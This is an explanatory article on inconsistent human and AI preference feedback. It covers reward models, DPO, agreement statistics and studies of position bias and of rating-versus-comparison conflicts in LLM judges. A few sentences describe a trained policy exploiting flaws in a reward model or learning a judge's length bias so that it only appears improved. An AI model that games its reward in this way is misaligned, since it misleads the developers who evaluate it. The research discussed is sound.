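# Inconsistent human and AI preference feedback, and its effects on training and evaluating language models

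## How preference feedback is collected and used

Preference feedback consists of judgements, by people or AI models, of how good a language model's answers are. Developers use it to train a model towards answers that its judges like better, and afterwards to rank the trained models. A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text, and that task does not favour helpful answers over rambling ones. Nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness, but most people can choose between two answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that this is often much easier than writing an ideal answer.

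The standard method dates from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2022. A textbook with the same title as the survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes three stages. Developers first train the base model to answer questions, using good examples. They then train a second model to score answers roughly as the annotators would, and finally adjust the first model until its answers score higher. According to the textbook, most of the innovation is now in training on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Such a program cannot grade tone or tact, though, and developers still pay for human judgements. For example, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers.

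### From a prompt to a label

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. One person asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an early Google model, gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such positions change and that a recent source is worth checking. The label marks GPT-4's answer (answer A) as preferred to Flan-T5-XXL's (answer B).

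The label records only which response the annotator chose, not why. The annotator may have chosen A because it was right (Zuma left office in 2018), because it sounded careful, or just because it was longer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that annotators may favor a confident answer even when it is wrong, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

Developers collect feedback as ratings or comparisons. In a rating, the annotator scores each answer separately, often from 1 to 7. In a comparison, the annotator sees two answers together and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of calling them equal. Ratings show how far apart two answers are, but answers to some tasks, such as writing a poem in the style of Shakespeare, are hard to rate. Comparing those answers is easier but doesn't show how much better one is. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal,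 Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both ratings and comparisons for the same answers and found that they often disagree.

An AI judge can give feedback in either format. The developer gives a language model the prompt, one or two answers and a description of what counts as good, and the model returns a number or a choice. Because such judges may favour whichever answer comes first, Bansal and colleagues showed their judge every pair twice, once in each order, and recorded a tie whenever the winner changed. This removes the order bias from the data, but the finished dataset does not distinguish pairs on which the judge contradicted itself from pairs it scored as equal.

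Developers lose more detail when they prepare the labels for training. They often reduce a ranking of several answers to pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer, as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes. They also often drop any record of how much better the chosen answer was rated.

### From labels to a score

Developers train a reward model on these labels so that it can score any answer, including answers no annotator has seen. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The training method depends on the format of the labels.

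For ratings, Bansal and colleagues rescale each score to a value $a'$ between 0 and 1 and minimise the squared error. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $f$ for the reward model, the regression loss is

$$L_{\text{rating}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sigma(f(x,y)) - a'(x,y)\right)^2\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose an annotator rates answer A 6 out of 7, which is rescaled to (6 − 1)/6, or 0.83. If the reward model currently outputs 1.0, then $\sigma(1.0)$ is 0.73, the squared error is about 0.01, and training raises the output slightly.

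Comparisons supply no target number, so developers turn to the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\left(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\right).$$

Training then looks for the scores that make the observed choices most likely. With $y_w$ for the winning answer and $y_l$ for the losing one, the loss is

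$$L_{\text{comparison}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\right)\right].$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is 0.82, so the model predicts that A wins 82% of the time. If the annotator picked A, the loss is 0.20. If the annotator picked B, the loss is 1.70, and training narrows the gap. A gap of 0 would give A a 50% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 would give it 95%. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the prediction or the loss, since the formula uses only the gap.

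The size of the gap comes from how often annotators disagree, since a single comparison records only which answer won. If eight annotators out of ten pick A, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 8/2, about 1.4. If all ten pick A, the data alone would push the gap up without limit. The method therefore needs some disagreement to produce a finite gap, and it treats disagreement as a sign that two answers are close. The comparison loss doesn't handle ties, and Bansal and colleagues dropped every "equal" pair before fitting. As a result, a near-tie stays in the data if the annotator guessed but is dropped if the annotator reported no difference.

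### From a score to a better model, and back to judges

"Policy" is the term researchers use for the model they are training or evaluating. The simplest way to improve its output is best-of-n, which doesn't change the policy's parameters. The policy generates n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the answer with the highest score becomes the output. A larger n raises the chance of finding a very good answer, but also of finding one that the reward model scores too highly.

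Reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that it does not drift towards odd answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. The quantity to maximise, for a policy $\pi$, is

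$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's answers have moved and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback follows the same steps with an AI judge's labels in place of people's. An early example is Constitutional AI, from 2022, in which a model writes two answers and an AI evaluator chooses between them.

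Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, dates from 2023 and skips the reward model. For each pair it raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces each answer's score with the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. It is simpler to run, but it makes the same assumption about where labels come from.

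To check whether the training worked, developers usually have the new policy and a reference model answer the same prompts, then ask human or AI annotators which answer is better. If the policy's answer wins on 290 of 500 prompts, its win rate is 58%. Public leaderboards work in much the same way, and many fit a Bradley-Terry model that scores whole language models instead of single answers. Evaluation therefore relies on the same kind of judgement as training, and sometimes on the same judge. If the training labels and the evaluator share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, a policy that learns this bias will appear to have improved.

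### Kinds of inconsistency

"Inconsistent" has six meanings in this literature. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, argues that an AI judge's reliability is not a single property, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) distinguishes a judge contradicting itself from a judge disagreeing with people.

| Kind | How it shows up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between formats | One annotator rates both answers and also compares them | A gets a 5 and B a 6, yet A wins the comparison |
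| Between repeated judgements | One annotator answers the same question again | A wins the first time and B the second |
| Between the two orders of a pair | One annotator sees A first, then B first | The answer shown first wins both times |
| Within triples | One annotator makes all three comparisons among three answers | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| Between people | Two people judge the same pair | One picks A, the other B |
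| Between people and AI judges | A person and an AI judge assess the same pair | The person picks A, the judge B |

How researchers treat ties can considerably change the measured rate of inconsistency. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a conflict between formats whenever the ratings and the comparison give different results. This includes reversals, where the ratings favor one response and the comparison favors the other, and pairs where the ratings are equal but the comparison picks a winner. A reversal is a contradiction, but equal ratings followed by a choice may only mean that a five-point scale was too coarse to show a small difference. *TrustJudge* also counts a violation when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. An annotator can reasonably produce that pattern if two differences too small to notice add up to a noticeable one.

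Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of repeated judgements that differ from the most common verdict. If a judge picks A 43 times out of 50, B six times and a tie once, the flip rate is 14%. A low flip rate does not rule out position bias. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate of zero, but would contradict itself on every pair when the order was swapped. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found milder cases among real judges. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, were almost perfectly repeatable but still clearly favoured one position.

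Researchers can detect all six kinds of inconsistency without knowing the correct answer, because they only need to compare two or more judgements. They cannot detect an error this way if the judge makes it every time. For example, a judge that put Jacob Zuma first in both orders, both formats and every repeat would pass every check on its own consistency. Comparing its judgements with a person's would reveal any disagreement, but not which of them was right.

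Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measure how much a judge's verdicts contradict one another. The judge compares every pair among six answers, in both orders, and they count the fewest verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. If the correct verdicts form a ranking, at least that many of the judge's verdicts are wrong. The true number of errors can be much higher, since a judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in only a quarter of all triples. Still, across thirteen judges, the count had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the error rate on questions with known answers. Those judges ranged from a small Llama model to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so general ability may account for much of that correlation.

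The argument does not apply to disagreement between people, who can prefer different answers without either being mistaken. Studies do not always separate this disagreement from inconsistency in a single judge. When Feng and colleagues tested human annotators, they gave the two orders of each pair of answers to different people, so their result for humans combines the effect of order with ordinary differences of opinion.

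### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same label. It is simple to understand but easy to misinterpret, because annotators who share a habit will often agree even without looking at the answers.

In a hypothetical example, a person and an AI judge each compare answers from a new model and an old one on 100 prompts, and each picks the new model 90 times. Both pick the new model on 82 prompts and the old one on 2, so they agree on 84%. If each had instead picked at random, choosing the new model 90% of the time, both would be expected to choose the new model on 81% of prompts (0.9 × 0.9) and the old one on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), for 82% agreement by chance.

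Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement gets beyond that level:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Here it is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), about 0.11. Had each annotator picked the two models equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% would have given a kappa of 0.68.

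Real figures usually lie between these. Yagubyan compared two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 questions and found 76% agreement with a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 2,391 comparisons with expert human labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and matched the experts 85% of the time. Correcting for chance probably explains only part of the gap between those two figures. With only two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. Ties probably explain the rest, because the 85% leaves out every pair that the experts called a tie.

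Kappa can also mislead by making agreement look worse than it is. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper from medical statistics, shows that kappa falls when one label is much more common than the others, even if the annotators agree nearly all the time. If the new model in the invented case really was better on nine prompts out of ten, two careful annotators would also have reached that nine-to-one split, and kappa would discount most of their correct agreement as chance. It helps to see both figures along with how common each label was.

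Neither figure shows who is right. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* uses "validity" for agreement with a gold standard and "reliability" for agreement between two raters when no gold standard exists. A judge's agreement with people counts as validity only if the human label is treated as correct.

### The assumption in dispute

Both reward-model losses treat a label as a noisy reading of one stable quality score. In the standard formulation, set out in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), each prompt-answer pair has a fixed, unknown reward that the developer tries to recover from labels. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) places the Bradley-Terry model among random utility models, in which an annotator perceives each answer's true score plus a random error and picks the answer with the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution,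 the probability of picking A over B is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls this a strong assumption. It assumes that each answer has a score, that the score is the same for every annotator, and that it does not change when the format changes, the answers swap places or a third answer is added. It also assumes that any remaining variation is chance error, which reverses the verdict most often when two scores are close.

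Some of this account can be tested. If it is right, contradictions should occur mostly on near-ties and fade as developers average over more labels. The formula also predicts some comparisons from others. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the odds are four to one in each case, so A must beat C at odds of sixteen to one, or 94% of the time. If A beat C only 60% of the time over many repeats, the gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

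Researchers who doubt the assumption relax different parts of it. Liu and colleagues describe a small change that multiplies the score gap by a number for each annotator's reliability. This still assumes that everyone judges by the same score. A larger change fits separate scores for different people or groups. The developer then has to decide whether to train towards the average, one group or a compromise, and Liu and colleagues see this choice as the central problem for statisticians. Neither change helps if an annotator had no settled view of the two answers before being asked, because then there is no score for the label to measure.

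## Ratings and comparisons of the same answers often disagree

A developer who has ratings for two answers can turn them into a comparison by picking the answer with the higher rating. This works only if annotators would have picked the same answer when shown both together. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and direct comparisons gave the same result on only 42% of pairs for an AI judge and 40.6% for people. These figures are a poor guide to current judges, because the AI judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is long out of date and the answers came from a model that was weak even for its time. But the study raised the question that later work examined, and its data show how much a disagreement rate depends on what counts as disagreement.

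### Collecting both kinds of feedback

Bansal and colleagues gathered about 5,200 instructions, most of them from Dolly, a public collection written by people. Alpaca-7B, a small model from early 2023, wrote five answers to each. GPT-3.5-Turbo then rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared them in pairs. For both tasks, the researchers prompted it to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. This gave them both kinds of feedback on about 42,000 pairs. The comparisons cost four times as much as the ratings ($600 against $150), because five answers need five ratings but form ten pairs, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged each pair twice, once in each order.

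They also had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, judge 500 of the pairs. Four workers compared the two answers in each pair, and four rated each answer. To get a single verdict, the researchers used three of the four workers, taking the majority vote for comparisons and the average score, rounded to a whole number, for ratings.

### What the tables show

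In both tables below, the rows show which answer had the higher rating and the columns show which answer won the comparison. Every figure is a percentage of all pairs.

GPT-3.5-Turbo, about 42,000 pairs:

| Higher rating | Comparison: answer 1 | Comparison: answer 2 | Comparison: equal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 9.7 | 21.6 |
| Answer 2 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 21.0 |
| Equal | 14.7 | 15.0 | 27.7 | 57.4 |
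| Total | 26.5 | 26.4 | 47.1 | 100 |

People, 500 pairs (rounding leaves some totals slightly off):

| Higher rating | Comparison: answer 1 | Comparison: answer 2 | Comparison: equal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 13.1 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 29.1 |
| Answer 2 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 9.3 | 30.0 |
| Equal | 12.4 | 15.1 | 13.3 | 40.8 |
| Total | 32.0 | 37.1 | 30.9 | 100 |

The two formats agree in the cells that run from the top left to the bottom right. For GPT-3.5-Turbo these add up to 42.0% (7.4 + 6.9 + 27.7), and for people to 40.6%. That leaves 58% and 59.4% of pairs as inconsistent, which Bansal and colleagues round to 60% in their abstract. (In their introduction they give the two figures the wrong way round.)

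Most of that 60% is not outright contradiction. Adding up the cells by type gives:

| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 27.7% | 13.3% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Reversal | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons disagree 60% of the time, but they favour opposite answers on only about one pair in eleven for the AI judge and one in seven for people.

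The overall share of reversals understates the disagreement, because a reversal requires a winner in both formats and most pairs didn't have one. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, both formats produced a winner on only 23.2% of pairs, and the winners differed on 38% of those. With people, both formats produced a winner on 41.5% of pairs, and the winners differed on 34% of those. If the winners had been picked at random, they would have differed on 50%.

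Cohen's kappa leads to a similarly poor result. If GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and comparisons had nothing to do with each other, but each kept its own share of ties and winners, they would still have matched on

$$0.574 \times 0.471 + 0.216 \times 0.265 + 0.210 \times 0.264 \approx 0.383$$

of pairs. The actual 0.42 is barely higher, and kappa is (0.42 − 0.383)/(1 − 0.383), or about 0.06. For people, chance agreement is 0.33 and kappa is about 0.11. This version of kappa counts a tie against a winner as just as bad as a reversal, which is harsh. If only the pairs with a winner in both formats count, kappa rises to about 0.23 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.32 for people. So the ratings did carry some information about who would win the comparison, but not much.

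### What the ties meant

Ties account for most of the inconsistency, and their source differs between the AI judge and the people.

GPT-3.5-Turbo could not declare a tie in a comparison because its prompt offered only "Output (a)" and "Output (b)". All of its ties are pairs on which the winner changed with the order of the answers. Its comparisons therefore contradicted each other on 47.1% of pairs, even without considering its ratings. In some of these pairs, the answers were probably close enough in quality to call a tie, but in others, position bias may have outweighed a real difference.

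Two-thirds of GPT-3.5-Turbo's measured consistency (27.7 of 42.0 points) comes from pairs with equal ratings on which its choice flipped with the order of the answers. These pairs count as agreement even though the choice depended on the order. The 52.9% of pairs on which the judge picked the same answer in both orders may be more informative. The ratings favoured that answer on 27% of these pairs, favoured the other answer on 17%, and were equal on 56%.

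The human workers had a tie option, but it was labeled "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". They called 30.9% of comparisons equal, while the ratings were equal on 40.8% of pairs. Some workers who saw no difference probably picked an answer anyway because of the label, which would count as an inconsistency if they had rated the two answers the same.

The rating scale itself produced ties. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most answers a 5 or a 6 and fewer than 5% of them a 7. A judge that gave only 5s and 6s, at random and equally often, would rate half of all pairs equal. People gave many more 7s, but a worker who has given a good answer the top score cannot rate a better one higher. Rounding the average ratings created more ties. If three workers give one answer 5, 6 and 6 and another 6, 6 and 7, both averages round to 6. Rounding can also widen a small difference. Averages of 4.33 and 4.67 become 4 and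 5, so a single point from one worker decides the winner.

GPT-3.5-Turbo was also told to think step by step before scoring an answer, but to print only its choice when comparing answers. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the model reasoning in only one format.

Bansal and colleagues also collected a third kind of feedback, in which annotators saw both answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. The order implied by these joint ratings differed from the order implied by separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. Annotators didn't have to pick a winner in this experiment, so forced choices can't be the whole explanation for the disagreement. Seeing a second answer may change how annotators rate the first. But the 58% again includes ties as well as reversals, so it's hard to say how often the joint ratings favoured the opposite answer.

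### Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons

A more basic problem with the human result is that 13 of the 26 workers gave ratings and the other 13 made comparisons. The result therefore shows that one group's ratings did not match another group's choices, not that any worker contradicted themselves. Some mismatch would have occurred even if both groups had used the same format.

Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's choice on each pair with the majority choice of the other three. They gave one point for a match and half a point when only one side called a tie, and the average score was 62.7%. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the human table average 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45.0%). By this rough measure, switching from comparisons to ratings lowered agreement no more than switching to another worker did.

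The format may still have affected people's judgments. The 63.1% comes from comparing the pooled views of three workers with those of three others. Pooled views should be steadier than one worker's choice, so the format could have influenced that figure. But the experiment cannot separate such an effect from ordinary disagreement. Asking the same workers for both ratings and comparisons, some days apart, would have done so.

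The researchers checked whether their result depended on the choice of workers by redrawing the three workers four times. The inconsistency rate varied with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. But each item had only four workers, so any two sets of three differed by at most one person. The check shows that no single worker was responsible for the result, but not what would have happened if the same people had used both formats.

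The AI data avoid this problem because the same model both rated and compared the answers. They are therefore better evidence that a single annotator's verdict can depend on the format, despite the trouble with ties. The result also held under small changes to the judge. The inconsistency rate was 56% for GPT-3.5-Turbo at a higher temperature (a setting that makes its output more random), 54% for a later version of it, and 50% for GPT-4, each plus or minus about four percentage points.

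### How close the answers were

Bansal and colleagues found that inconsistent pairs tended to be closer in quality. Among pairs with unequal ratings in the human data, the average rating gap was 1.58 points when the higher-rated answer won the comparison and 1.28 when it lost. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the gaps were 1.22 and 1.12.

Ratings are whole numbers, so the smallest possible gap here is 1, and an average of 1.12 means that at least 88% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's reversals involved a one-point gap. But at least 78% of the pairs on which it was consistent did too, so a one-point gap is a weak predictor of a reversal. Among people, a fourth worker's rating differed from the rounded average of the other three by 1.08 points on average. The typical gap between the two answers in people's reversed pairs was not much larger than this disagreement over a single answer.

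In the comparisons, the four workers also leaned less strongly towards one answer when the pair was inconsistent, with an average preference score of 0.36, against 0.50 for consistent pairs. Length doesn't seem to be the cause, since the preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words.

Some reversals involved a gap of more than one point. In a smaller exercise with 50 instructions, Bansal and colleagues asked workers to explain their verdicts. One instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question using the word "peeling". The question had to be 15 to 30 words long and name PersonX and PersonY once each, with PersonX as the answer. Both of Alpaca's answers failed because neither contained a blank. The first was a short question about which of two people was better at peeling oranges. The second was a rambling story about an orange, a knife and a sip of juice, followed by a question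 about who was peeling the orange and the answer to it.

The short answer got ratings of 4, 4 and 5 from three workers, and the story got 2, 1 and 2. The raters had checked the story against the instructions and complained that it was too long and repeated the names. But in the comparison, two out of three workers chose the story. One thought it made more sense. The other liked that it turned the task into a riddle, and found the short answer "kind of boring in comparison".

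This example illustrates how a rater might work through a list of requirements while someone comparing two failed attempts picks the more entertaining one. But it is weak evidence, because the raters and the comparers were again different people, and there would have been no reversal if one of the two workers who chose the story had voted the other way. The direction of the disagreement also differs between examples. In the pair that Bansal and colleagues describe in their abstract, the raters preferred the denser answer and the comparers preferred the more accurate one, whereas here the comparers chose the denser answer.

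### Results with later judges

In 2025, Wang and colleagues also measured how often ratings and comparisons conflict, and found much lower rates. They too counted it as a conflict when one method gave a tie and the other picked a winner. On 10,800 pairs, with a five-point rating scale, the conflict rate was 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 24% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with the 58% Bansal and colleagues had found for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

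The choice of answers probably explains much of the difference. Bansal and colleagues compared answers that one small model wrote to the same instruction. Wang and colleagues used answers from a range of models and balanced the data so that every rating level was equally common, which leaves more pairs with an obvious winner. An inconsistency rate depends on both the judge and the set of answers, so it makes little sense to report a rate without identifying both.

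Wang and colleagues also tested whether coarse scales caused the conflict. If a judge assigns a 90% probability to a score of 4 and 10% to a 5 for one answer, and splits 60–40 for another, it will give both answers a 4. In their method, the judge scores each answer out of 100, and the possible scores are averaged, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so the two answers no longer tie. (On the five-point scale they would get 4.1 and 4.4.) This cut the conflict rate from 23% to 15% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 28% to 23% for GPT-4o, so coarse scores explain only part of the conflict.

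Feng and colleagues tested thirteen judges later in 2025 and varied the difficulty of the pairs on purpose. For the easy pairs, six models of very different ability answered each question, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to a Llama model with one billion parameters. For the hard pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers. The judges scored each answer twice, and the researchers averaged the two scores. They counted a match when the answer with the higher average also won the comparison. The results for six of the judges were:

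| Judge | Match on easy pairs | Match on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 77.7% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.2% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 53.1% | 20.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46.2% | 38.4% |

GPT-5-Chat had the highest match rate of all thirteen judges on both sets, but its rate still fell by nearly half on the hard pairs. Hard pairs matter most for training and for best-of-n, where the judge chooses among several answers from the same model. Ratings and comparisons agreed fairly often on easy pairs, which are more like those in a benchmark that ranks different models.

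Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had a higher agreement rate on hard pairs than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the rate is hardly a plausible measure of which model judges better. Ties may explain this result. If a judge gives six good answers the same score, no answer is rated higher, so its comparisons have nothing to match, however sensible they are. Agreement on hard pairs also varied widely by subject, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings and comparisons agreed 51% of the time for mathematics but only 24% for questions of fact. Two attempts at a mathematics problem by the same model can still differ clearly, since one may be right and the other wrong.

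Feng and colleagues also repeated the test without letting the judges explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. On easy pairs, nine of the thirteen judges then matched less often, with GPT-5-Chat dropping to 73.6%. On hard pairs, nine matched more often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose to 40.4%. For most judges, reasoning first seems to improve agreement between the formats on easy pairs but reduce it on hard ones, which is another reason to be wary of the mismatched prompts in the 2023 study.

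*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) provides good evidence of some improvement since GPT-3.5-Turbo, even though GPT-5-Chat's 41.5% on hard pairs is close to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 42%. The judge was the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so the study does not test a 2026 judge. GPT-5 rated answers from 0 to 100 and also compared them, with a tie allowed, on 7,000 pairs. Its ratings tied on 59.8% of pairs, slightly more than GPT-3.5-Turbo's had on a seven-point scale. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores. In comparisons, it called a tie on only 3.9% of pairs.

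At least 55.9% of pairs (59.8 − 3.9) must have had equal ratings but a winner in the comparison. By the 2023 method of counting, GPT-5's ratings and comparisons could therefore have matched on at most 44.1% of pairs, even if they never favored opposite answers.

When GPT-5 rated two answers equally but the reference scores supplied with the data favoured one, its direct comparison usually agreed with those scores. There were 3,662 such pairs. GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of these comparisons, and Landesberg found that it was 78.5% accurate against the reference scores. In these cases, GPT-5 could detect a difference when it saw both answers that its ratings had not shown. The results do count as inconsistent, but a developer who wanted to know which answer was better could have trusted the comparison.

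That advice does not apply to every judge. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini rate answers on a ten-point scale and found average gaps of only 0.19 and 0.36 points between the two answers in a pair. The judges still picked winners when comparing answers directly, but where the ratings were nearly equal, they often picked a different winner when they repeated the same comparison. The study used only 29 questions, and its judges were weaker than GPT-5. Landesberg's results also suggest that the size of the difference matters, since GPT-5's comparisons were 66.3% accurate when the reference scores were close and 94.1% accurate when they were far apart.

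## View one: inconsistency is mostly noise between near-equal answers

A judge comparing two almost equally good answers has little reason to prefer either one, and may pick A the first time and B the second. If most contradictions arise this way, they should do little damage, because the misordered answers are nearly equal in quality and errors in both directions should cancel out over many comparisons. Bruno Brocai and Maria Becker made the strongest case for this view in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (September 2026). They argue that the usual measures of consistency mostly count contradictions on near-ties, and that developers who rely on these measures may reject judges that rank answers well.

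### What one changed verdict costs

The argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A's score is higher than B's by $\Delta$, A wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ and B wins with probability $\sigma(-\Delta)$. The first probability is $e^{\Delta}$ times the second, so

$$\log \sigma(\Delta) - \log \sigma(-\Delta) = \Delta.$$

Each verdict adds one of these two logarithms to the log-likelihood, which developers maximise when they fit the scores. Changing a verdict from the stronger answer to the weaker one therefore lowers the log-likelihood by exactly the gap.

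| | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the stronger answer wins | 55% | 95% |
| Log-likelihood if the stronger answer wins | −0.60 | −0.05 |
| Log-likelihood if the weaker answer wins | −0.80 | −3.05 |
| Cost of changing the verdict | 0.2 | 3 |
| Chance that two independent verdicts differ | 50% | 9% |

By this measure, one changed verdict at a gap of 3 counts as much as fifteen at a gap of 0.2. Even a judge that followed the model perfectly would contradict itself on about half the pairs with a gap of 0.2. An unweighted consistency rate therefore depends heavily on how many near-ties the test includes.

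The log-likelihood measures how surprising a changed verdict is, but it doesn't quite measure how much the change damages the ranking. If every answer meets every other answer once, the Bradley-Terry model ranks them by number of wins. A changed verdict moves one win from one answer to another, regardless of the gap in their scores. The gap matters when errors repeat. Suppose a judge always picks the answer a person would reject. At a gap of 0.2, the stronger answer's chance of winning drops from 55% to 45%, which hardly changes its expected number of wins, but at a gap of 3 it drops from 95% to 5%.

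Brocai and Becker similarly say that errors on distant pairs tend to push an answer's score in one direction, while errors on near-ties average out. But near-tie errors average out only if they are independent. A judge that settles every near-tie in favour of the longer answer will raise the scores of all long answers a little, and more comparisons won't correct this.

### Sixty per cent agreement, different rankings

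Brocai and Becker ran a simulation to isolate the effect of where errors fall. They drew true scores from a normal distribution and used the Bradley-Terry formula to generate a simulated person's choices. They then created judges that each matched those choices on exactly 60% of pairs. Some judges made their errors mainly on near-ties, some evenly across all pairs, and some on distant pairs. The rankings became much less accurate as the errors moved towards distant pairs, even though agreement stayed at 60%.

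Two judges can have the same agreement rate even if one gets the obvious cases right and relies on length for the close ones, while the other does the opposite. The first would be far more useful for ranking.

The simulation assumes the Bradley-Terry model, so it can't show that real judges err in this way. The size of the effect also depends on the settings. Agreement of 60% is low (the best judge that Norman and colleagues tested matched experts on 85% of pairs), and the differences between the simulated judges shrank as agreement rose. They also shrank when judges flipped a coin on near-ties instead of disagreeing with the person. A coin flip is wrong half the time, so keeping agreement at 60% meant putting more of the disagreements on distant pairs.

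### The test on school texts and student essays

Brocai and Becker then tested six real judges on two collections of writing. One was 200 excerpts from English school texts, which teachers had compared in pairs for how easy they would be for students to understand. The other was 200 essays by tenth-graders about software that detects emotions in faces, which human graders had scored from 1 to 6. The judges were small models: GPT-5.4 nano and mini from OpenAI, two Ministral 3 models from Mistral, and two Gemma 3 models from Google. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted it as consistent on a pair if it chose the same text both times. They fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to each judge's verdicts and measured its rank correlation with the human ranking (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation).

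These are the results for the school texts:

| Judge | Consistent, all pairs | Consistent, closest quarter | Consistent, most distant quarter | Rank correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
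| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma 3 4B contradicted itself on 78% of pairs and GPT-5.4 nano on 22%, yet Gemma's ranking was almost as accurate. Whenever Gemma's choice changed with the order, it had picked whichever text came first. Those pairs were treated as ties, and the remaining verdicts, most of them on texts that were far apart, were enough to recover a rough ranking but not to order the texts in the middle.

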